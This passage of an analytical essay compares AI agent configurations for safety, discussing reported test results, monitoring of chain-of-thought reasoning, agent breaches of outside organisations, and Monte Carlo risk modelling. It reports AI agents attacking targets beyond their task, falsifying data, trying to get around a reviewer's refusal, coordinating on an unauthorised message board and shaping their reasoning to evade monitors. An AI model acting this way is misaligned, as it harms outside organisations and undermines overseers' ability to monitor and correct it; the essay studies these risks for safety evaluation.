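The card also contains the kind of crossed comparison the coding company needs. OpenAI put four models in realistic workplace software and counted how often they caused harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. It tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

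| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

The policy lowered the overall rate for every model, so someone could have used these results to predict correctly which configuration would do better on an untested model, but not by how much. Someone who knew only the first three models' results might have expected the policy to lower Astra's rate to about 1.4%. The policy may have added little because OpenAI had already trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which the policy also requires. Astra's data-leak rate was slightly higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%), though a difference that small could be chance.

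Access levels show an interaction too. These are the shares of legitimate security tasks that two models completed:

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Under standard access, refusals and blocks largely determine the result, so the better model's skill improves results only under Daybreak Blue. Opening access raised completion of defence-testing tasks by 58 points for Sol and 69.5 for Astra. These tasks are useful, but attackers can use the same skills, so the gap in risk between the two access levels probably widened as well.

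OpenAI says it trained Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers in order to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This removes one possible common cause of failure, a mistake in shared training data, but it can't remove all of them. For example, some of the classifiers read Astra's own activations, so a request that the model internally represents as harmless might get past both safeguards.

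### A test with the classifiers switched off

The UK AI Security Institute also tested how Astra behaves when it is stuck on a difficult cybersecurity exercise and seems to have internet access by accident. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, against organisations outside the exercise. Other language models simulated everything, so nobody was harmed. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

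Customers use Astra with the classifiers on. If turning them on doesn't change what the model attempts, the test implies that at most 29.2% of runs in that configuration would end in an attack under the same conditions. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to that limit, depending on how many of these attacks the classifiers miss. The limit might not hold, though, because a blocked agent may try other routes. In another OpenAI test, where a reviewer refused one of the agent's commands, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

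The comparison between the two models also depends on the classifiers. Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's with the classifiers off, and that ratio holds with them on only if they miss the same share of both models' attacks. If they missed half of Sol's attacks and a tenth of Astra's, Sol would complete attacks in 3.2% of runs and Astra in 2.9%, reversing the order.

The wording of the exercise mattered a great deal. In the same series, OpenAI reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. One sentence in a scaffold might make as large a difference as a classifier. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found a similar effect in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 in which the prompt explained what harm false data would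 do. The first rate would have produced about 34 cases in those 20,000 runs.

Both testers warn that Astra often recognised that it was being tested. The Institute doesn't know whether Astra attacked because it believed the targets were simulated. If so, the rate of attacks outside tests could be much lower, but Astra could still attack real systems that it mistook for simulated ones.

OpenAI's test of respect for boundaries ranked the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them extremely hard tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Both tests concern agents that fail at a hard cyber task and could cheat, but a company that read only one test would reach a different conclusion about which model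 is safer depending on which test it read.

### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Some safeguards depend on a property of the base model that a developer can lose unintentionally. Astra writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it acts, and OpenAI's monitors check that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

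OpenAI compared monitors that read different inputs. Its score combines how often a monitor detects a given behaviour with how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent.

| What the monitor reads | Score on Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions | Lower at most lengths of output |

The change of model therefore improved the performance of monitors limited to actions and worsened that of monitors that could read the reasoning, which is the worst case for cancellation. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better. The gain for monitors of actions is also partly accidental. In one test both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. A later model might hide them better.

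For the coding company, a monitor's input could matter more than which developer's model it runs on. If both candidate monitors rely on the agent's reasoning, both get worse when the agent writes down less of it, even if one comes from another developer. A monitor like the one in Claude Code, which reads the agent's commands and ignores its commentary, would not be affected.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often omits the evidence a monitor needs. The difference mostly disappears when the reasoning is longer. However, control over the reasoning rose sharply. When told to shape its reasoning in some way, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately little. This is a drawback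 of announcing a monitor, to be weighed against the deterrent effect in the earlier example.

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they measure capability more than propensity. In one such test, a specialised monitor that read everything caught nearly all the sabotage. The production system did less well at giving Astra's sabotage the top priority rating, which alerts the security team immediately.

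OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Part of the evidence for this depends on monitoring, which has been weakened. In the replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, and OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, because Astra wrote less down, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. Such a large drop seems unlikely, and other tests also favour Astra, but the comparison is unfair if the monitor works less well on one of the models.

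The decline also affects customers differently depending on how they connect. OpenAI added monitoring to Astra's use of tools outside the company, but in one of its developer interfaces, OpenAI can't link certain requests into a full record or pause the conversation automatically. Outsiders who want to run their own monitor see at most summaries of the reasoning. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

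### What the Hugging Face agents had in common

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

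These agents had the same developer and presumably much the same training, so they may have been inclined to make the same choice. They faced the same evaluation, in which the tasks were hard enough to encourage cheating and the isolation failed. They could also read each other's messages. Under the engineering definition given earlier, the weights and the environment can be common causes, but the definition excludes cascades, such as one agent persuading another.

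If the agents' messages to each other caused the attacks, cutting off communication would be enough to prevent them, but if the weights were the cause, the same agents might attack something even when completely isolated from each other. The figure of 700 doesn't show which was the cause, because all the possible causes were present at once.

OpenAI later built tests around parts of the incident and ran them on two models:

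| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target during very hard tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Considered, during those tasks, whether other agents were present | 43% | Under 4% |
| Engaged with a planted message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the board's improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

Sol attacked in more than half the runs of the test with the planted target. OpenAI describes no message board in that test, so an agent can go beyond its task without messages. Messages can matter too, because Sol obeyed instructions on the planted message board in about half the runs, although no real agent had written them. Astra read from the same board and obeyed none of the instructions. This suggests that the danger of a shared board depends heavily on the model, at least for these two.

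The percentages don't show how many of the 700 would have acted alone, because OpenAI chose the hardest tasks for one test and repeatedly revised the other to provoke the behaviour. To separate the board's effect from the model's, researchers would have to rerun the original tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, with and without the board, using at least two models.

The large number of agents can also make the results seem more certain than they are. If the choices of any two agents had a correlation of only 0.1, by the formula for panels of judges, 1,200 agents would be worth about ten independent ones. If they all followed a few early messages, the incident is close to a single observation.

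OpenAI responded by tightening isolation, extending its monitoring and introducing alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. At the same time, it kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until they met the new security requirements. Even if no further incident had followed, that might only have been because fewer agents were running.

### Breaches by different models

Anthropic's incidents involved more than one set of weights. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some of which dated back to April. Because different models misbehaved under similar conditions, the test environment is an obvious possible cause. A test that accidentally allows internet access endangers outsiders whichever model is being tested.

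The environment is only part of the explanation, because an agent still has to use the route. All three models came from one developer and may have learned similar habits. OpenAI's card quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they went out of bounds. That belief is correct in most cybersecurity exercises, but in a misconfigured one it can lead a model to attack somebody's real systems. This could connect the two causes, since several models trained on such exercises could make the same mistake.

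An outside contractor could be a common cause in the same way. If several developers bought their test environments from one firm, a single error by that firm could expose agents with entirely different weights, so changing the base model would not protect against it.

Incident reports are weak evidence for ranking configurations because they rarely include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also depend on how well breaches are detected. Suppose one configuration has 20 breaches a year and its monitor detects 18, while another has 60 and its monitor detects 6. Someone comparing published incidents would choose the second configuration, even though it has three times as many breaches.

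## Risk models that rank configurations

Published incidents rarely show which of two configurations is safer, so a company may have to estimate this with a risk model. The model combines inputs such as the agent's rate of harmful attempts and each monitor's miss rate into an estimate of harm. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, analysts usually run the model thousands of times with different plausible values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The ranking can depend on whether both configurations get the same values in each run.

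### One draw for every configuration

Take the earlier example, in which a model makes 1, 10 or 100 harmful attempts per million tasks, with equal probability. Configuration A lets 50% of them through and configuration B lets 20% through. A simulation that compares the two has four steps:

1. Draw the unknowns that the configurations share, such as the model's rate of harmful attempts.
2. For each configuration, draw the unknowns that belong to it alone, such as the exact miss rate of its monitor.
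3. Calculate the risk of each configuration, using the same shared draw for both.
4. Record which one is safer and by how much, then start again with new draws.

If the miss rates are known, A is riskier than B in every run. If the analyst draws one rate for A and another for B, A is riskier in only two-thirds of runs. The other third come from the impossible combinations of rates described earlier.

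The miss rates are also uncertain, and the model needs to draw one separately for each monitor. Suppose, as before, that the company tested each monitor on 50 harmful commands, and A's missed 25 while B's missed 10. If each run uses the same rate of attempts for both configurations but a separately drawn miss rate for each monitor, B is still safer in more than 99% of runs.

An analyst can also make the mistake of using one shared value for a quantity that differs between configurations. Suppose A and B use different scaffolds, and B's might multiply the agent's rate of harmful attempts by 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 compared with A's. The company should still draw the model's underlying rate once per run, but also draw a multiplier and apply it only to B. If the four multipliers are equally likely and the miss rates are exactly 50% for A and 20% for B, B is safer in three-quarters of runs. An analyst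 who assumed that both scaffolds produce the same rate would report that B is safer in 100% of runs.

### Dependent sampling in life-cycle assessment

Environmental analysts have argued about the same choice for years in life-cycle assessment, which adds up the environmental effects of making, using and disposing of a product. Two products often depend on the same power stations and transport, whose emissions nobody knows exactly. Each run can use one set of values for both products (*dependent sampling*) or a separate set for each (*independent sampling*).

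*Product Carbon Footprints and Their Uncertainties in Comparative Decision Contexts* (Henriksson, Heijungs and colleagues, 2015) uses dependent sampling to compare catfish from 36 small family farms and 36 large corporate farms in Vietnam. In each of 1,000 simulations, the researchers gave both kinds of farm the same values for the shared parts of the supply chain and for the warming effect of each gas. They drew the fish ponds' emissions separately for each kind of farm because the ponds are different.

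The footprint estimates for each kind of farm varied widely. But when the researchers subtracted one estimate from the other within each run, the family farms had a higher footprint by a median of 824 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of fish (p < 0.001).

That p-value is less informative than the comparison itself, because an analyst can lower it by running more simulations. A product that did better in 55% of 1,000 runs would pass a simple significance test (p ≈ 0.002), even though the model gives it only about a 55% chance of being the better product. A company ranking configurations would learn more from the share of runs in which each one does better and the size of the differences.

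Dependent sampling also requires that the products share the uncertain quantity. Henriksson and colleagues give the example of aluminium, whose emissions can differ by a factor of a hundred between countries and whose origin is often impossible to trace. They suggest comparing products using a global average for the metal. This is reasonable if nobody knows where either manufacturer buys its metal. But if one buys from Iceland and the other from China, a shared value hides what may be the largest difference between their products, much as a shared rate of attempts would hide the effect of a scaffold.

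The dispute began over computing time, since dependent sampling requires recalculating a large database for every comparison. In 2016 Qin and Suh proposed calculating the spread of each product's results once and storing it, which in their example reduced the computation from 1,000 minutes to 15 seconds. Heijungs, Henriksson and Guinée (2017), in *Pre-calculated LCI systems with uncertainties cannot be used in comparative LCA*, objected that stored spreads lack the information needed for a paired comparison. They predicted "a large overestimation" of the uncertainty in comparisons.

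Suh and Qin (2017), in *Pre-calculated LCIs with uncertainties revisited*, agreed that comparisons need dependent sampling in principle, but said their critics had not substantiated the prediction. They checked 1,869 emissions and resource flows for each of 100 processes, about 186,900 results in all. Spreads from fully dependent sampling were on average 6.9% wider than those from stored values, so the stored values slightly *understated* the uncertainty.

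This result does not refute the objection, because the test looked at the inputs to a single product. An analyst adds those inputs together, but subtracts when comparing two products, and the covariance in the variance formula changes sign between the two. Suppose two quantities each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9:

| | Shared draws | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of their sum | 1.95 | 1.41 |
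| Standard deviation of their difference | 0.45 | 1.41 |

If shared inputs push both products in the same direction, drawing those inputs separately for each product makes the sum look too certain and the difference look too uncertain. Suh and Qin suggested correcting for the missing dependence by multiplying the spread by 1.069, including in comparisons. In a comparison, this widens a spread that is already too wide, so it makes the error worse.

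If a developer has several products built on one model and draws the model's properties separately for each product when estimating risk, it will be too unsure which products are safer and too confident that they won't all turn out to be dangerous.

In *Does the use of pre-calculated uncertainty values change the conclusions*, Qin and Suh (2018) then tested comparisons directly, using 10,000 random pairs of results from a large database and another 10,000 pairs in which both processes produce electricity. For each pair, they ran 1,000 simulations with dependent sampling and 1,000 with stored values. They declared a winner if one member had the lower value in at least 70%, 80% or 90% of runs.

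| Share of runs needed to win | Random pairs where only one method found a winner | Electricity pairs where only one method found a winner | Pairs with opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 267 | 549 | 0 |
| 80% | 371 | 755 | 0 |
| 90% | 533 | 1,053 | 0 |

The two methods gave the same result for most pairs and never produced opposite winners. Qin and Suh conclude that analysts who lack the computing power for the full method can acceptably use stored values instead, but not to claim a narrow win over a competitor.

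The absence of opposite winners is weaker support than it seems, because the stricter thresholds make opposite winners almost mathematically impossible. If A emits more than B in 90% of shared runs, B can exceed any given level at most 10 percentage points more often than A. Separate draws from the same two distributions can therefore put B above A in at most 59.5% of runs, far short of the 90% needed for the opposite verdict. With separate draws, the analyst is more likely to miss a winner that exists than to pick the wrong one.

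That happens in the company's example, where B is safer at every possible rate but, with separate draws, wins in only two-thirds of runs, below even the 70% threshold. Two configurations of one model probably share more than two power plants do, so the 5.3% and 10.5% at the strictest threshold may be too low for them. Qin and Suh acknowledge that two slight variants of one design would overlap much more, but point out that an analyst can leave the variants' common direct inputs out of the comparison. The company could do the same by ignoring the rate of attempts and comparing 50% with 20%, as long as the rate doesn't affect those percentages.

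### Risk models for AI

A model of AI risk has to account for dependence between the options it compares and between the safeguards within each option. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with dependence inside one system. They complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk.

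One tool they recommend is the *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is an event or a quantity and each arrow shows that one node affects the probabilities of another. For the coding agent, the company could draw a node for the hidden disposition, with arrows to the agent's rate of harmful actions and the monitor's miss rate. Each run would draw the disposition first, then the two rates that depend on it. Without the arrow to the monitor's miss rate, the network would treat the two rates as independent, the same assumption that led the analyst in the earlier example to choose the wrong monitor.

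Another tool, the *copula*, sets how strongly two quantities move together without changing the distribution of either. For two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful commands, a copula could raise the share that both miss from 1% to the 3.25% in the earlier example with easy and hard commands. But it doesn't represent the reason for the overlap, so it can't predict the joint rate once the company replaces one of the safeguards. A network that includes the cause can predict the new rate if its arrows are right. Touzet and colleagues warn that a network's structure is itself a strong assumption and hard to validate.

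To rank two configurations, the company needs one network that contains both, with a single node for each property they share. Touzet and colleagues outline a different use, in which each developer models its own system, independent experts audit the model, and a regulator compares the result with a preset limit. Sharing draws between systems would not affect that verdict, because the regulator judges each system alone. But if the regulator used two of these reports to rank products built on the same base model, it would have the same problem as an analyst with stored carbon footprints.

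Developers could avoid this by reporting more than one curve. Touzet and colleagues adopt a scale by Paté-Cornell (1996) for how fully an analysis describes uncertainty. At level 4, the analyst draws a single curve that gives the probability of harm at or above each amount, combining chance with ignorance. At level 5, the analyst draws a family of curves, whose spread shows how much the data or the experts disagree. A and B could each have three curves, one for each possible rate of attempts, so that readers could compare A with B at the same rate.

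Each curve would still include chance variation. At 10 attempts per million tasks, A would cause five harmful events on average and B would cause two. If the events occur independently, A will still cause fewer than B in about 9% of periods of a million tasks, however much the company learns about the model.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in a band, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. As Touzet and colleagues summarise it, the suggested formula for likelihood is

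P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

These probabilities can be multiplied even if the events are dependent, because each takes the previous event as given. If two configurations run on the same model and neither scaffold adds to its capability, the first factor is the same for both and cancels in the ratio of their risks. Safeguards affect the other two factors. An assessor who splits one of these into the miss rates of two safeguards has to use the second safeguard's miss rate on what the first has missed. For the safeguards with easy and hard commands, that rate was 32.5%, although each missed only 10% overall.

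The framework is designed to produce absolute estimates, and it uses broad bands because there is little data on rare, severe events. Broad bands can hide a ranking that is more certain than either estimate. Suppose each band covered a factor of ten, with boundaries at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 harmful events per million tasks. A and B would then fall in the same band at each of the three possible attempt rates, although B is always safer by a factor of 2.5. Recording that ratio next to the bands would preserve this information.

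SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) comes closer to a comparison because it models cyberattacks with and without AI. The baseline without AI uses MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The model then ties its estimates to indicators of AI skill, represents each scenario as a Bayesian network and samples from it. Its results include the relative increase in expected harm when attackers use AI.

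The situations with and without AI have many unknowns in common, such as the number of attackers. Suppose there are either 10 or 1,000 attackers, with equal probability, and AI doubles each one's chance of success. If each simulation run uses the same number of attackers for both situations, harm doubles in every run. If each run draws the two numbers separately, the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it is 0.02, 2 or 200, and its average is about 51. The ratio of the two *expected* harms is 2 under either method, so it is a safer summary than the average of the ratios from individual runs.

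To adapt this approach to two configurations, a company would have to add their safeguards to the network. An attacker skilled enough to get past a classifier may also be better at evading a monitor, so the network would need arrows from attacker skill to both. Touzet and colleagues add that attackers adapt, using what they learn from a hundred failed attempts in the next one. A model that treats attempts as independent would therefore understate the risk of an eventual breach.

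### The value of knowing about a disposition

The choice between the same-model monitor and the outside monitor shows what a shared draw does when the unknown is a hidden disposition. Each run first draws whether the agent has the disposition, with a probability of 5%, and then applies the answer to both monitors. These are the harmful actions that get through per 10,000 tasks, using the figures behind the earlier 1/36 threshold:

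| | No disposition (95% of runs) | Disposition (5% of runs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model monitor | 0.5 | 45 | 2.725 |
| Outside monitor | 1.5 | 10 | 1.925 |
| Whichever is better in that run | 0.5 | 10 | 0.975 |

Without further information, the company should choose the outside monitor and expect 1.925 harmful actions to get through per 10,000 tasks. If it could learn the truth first, it would choose the better monitor each time and expect 0.975, a reduction of 0.95. The whole reduction comes from the 95% of cases in which the company could safely switch to the same-model monitor.

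Drawing the disposition separately for each monitor would leave the first two averages unchanged but lower the third to about 0.57. Knowing the truth would then seem to prevent 1.35 harmful actions instead of 0.95. The error comes from impossible runs in which the agent has the disposition under one monitor but not the other, so the company appears to avoid the disposition by changing monitors.

A real test will not reveal the truth every time. Let *d* be the probability that a test exposes the disposition if it exists, and suppose the test never raises a false alarm. If the company switches to the same-model monitor after a clean result, the test saves

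1.75*d* − 0.8

harmful actions per 10,000 tasks. A test with an 80% chance of exposing the disposition saves 0.6. A test with a 40% chance gives a negative result in this formula, which means that the company should keep the outside monitor even after a clean result, so the test has no value for this choice.

These figures help set a budget for testing. If the agent carries out ten million tasks a year and each harmful action costs $200, a perfect test is worth at most $190,000 a year and the 80% test $120,000. The company might pay more, because a positive result could also lead it to retrain the model or delay the release.

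It could also avoid the question by running both monitors and letting either one block a command. If the second monitor doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the pair lets through at most 0.975 harmful actions on average, which is at least as good as choosing one monitor with perfect knowledge. Using a test to choose one monitor would then save only the expense and false alarms of the other.

### Where the probabilities could come from

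The 5% is invented, and the company would have to find a better estimate, perhaps from earlier models. Suppose auditors had examined 20 similar models and found a disposition of this kind in one. That suggests a probability of 5%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, which includes the 2.8% threshold. The auditors could also have missed some dispositions, and the new model may not resemble the old ones.

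With so little data, the company would probably ask experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend formal procedures for this, such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They also recommend training experts to give calibrated probabilities and choosing a diverse panel. Such procedures can reduce some biases, such as the tendency to overrate a risk because of a recent, vivid incident, but they can't provide evidence that none of the experts has.

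The ranking can depend on how the company combines the experts' answers. Suppose three equally credible experts put the probability of the disposition at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their median is 1%, which favours the same-model monitor, but their average is 3.7%, which favours the outside monitor. To minimise expected harm, the company should use the average, because the expected number of harmful actions rises linearly with the probability. The highest estimate then largely determines the choice, so the company should examine the reasons for it especially carefully.

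Experts may also agree on a ranking while disagreeing about how many harmful events to expect. One might expect 10 from A and 4 from B, and another 100 from A and 40 from B. A simulation should pick one expert per run and use that expert's answers for both configurations. If it took A's figure from the first expert and B's from the second, it would compare 10 with 40 and rank B as more harmful, which neither expert believes.

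Some estimates start from test results. Touzet and colleagues describe a study by Murray (2025) in which cybersecurity experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to succeed at one step of an attack. This method works for a capability that tests can measure, but a disposition that tests have never elicited has no comparable score.

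Language models can also produce the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* includes one Delphi process with people and another with language models. For the coding agent, the company should at least avoid asking a model with the same weights, because whatever makes the agent treat a stolen password as acceptable might also make that model give a low estimate.

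### Relative and absolute risk

Henriksson and colleagues want analysts to treat carbon footprints as strictly relative. They note that consumers have a daily allowance for nutrients but not for greenhouse gases, so a single figure on a label has little meaning. Safety is different because a regulator or a company can set a limit on acceptable harm. The main objection to ranking configurations by relative risk is that one that is clearly safer than the others may still exceed that limit.

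This can happen even in the simplest example. B is safer than A in every run of the simulation, and it lets through 0.2, 2 or 20 harmful events per million tasks, with an average of 7.4. If the limit is 5, B's average is above it, and so is its actual rate in one run out of three. The company can be certain that B is safer than A and still have good reason not to release either configuration.

A relative standard can also allow risk to accumulate. If a company accepts any release that is at most 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases could make the product 2.6 times as risky without breaking the rule. Total harm also depends on how much customers use the product. If a configuration causes 40% as much harm per task as another, but is so much cheaper that customers run three times as many tasks, it causes 20% more harm in total.

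However, absolute estimates may be too uncertain to use for enforcing a limit. If the company doesn't know the rate of attempts to within a factor of a hundred, it can't say with confidence that B meets a limit of 5. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn against giving numbers too much weight just because they look precise. Some methods, such as MARIA, a 2025 framework for assessing marginal risk, therefore compare systems without absolute estimates. Such a comparison can support replacing one system with another, but it can't establish that the replacement is safe enough.

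A company can use the same simulation to check configurations against a risk limit and to rank them, because sharing draws between configurations doesn't change the distribution of each one's own risk. It can first check how often each configuration exceeds the limit, then rank those that pass by their differences within runs. If none passes, the company needs to restrict access, add a safeguard or wait.

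For the worst outcomes, the company may not want to rely on estimated probabilities at all. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors and found that all of them combine probabilistic estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They consider such guarantees hard to obtain for current AI models, because developers can't fully explain how the models work. The software around the model is easier to inspect, so the company could require that the agent never hold credentials for a customer's production database, whichever monitor ranks best.
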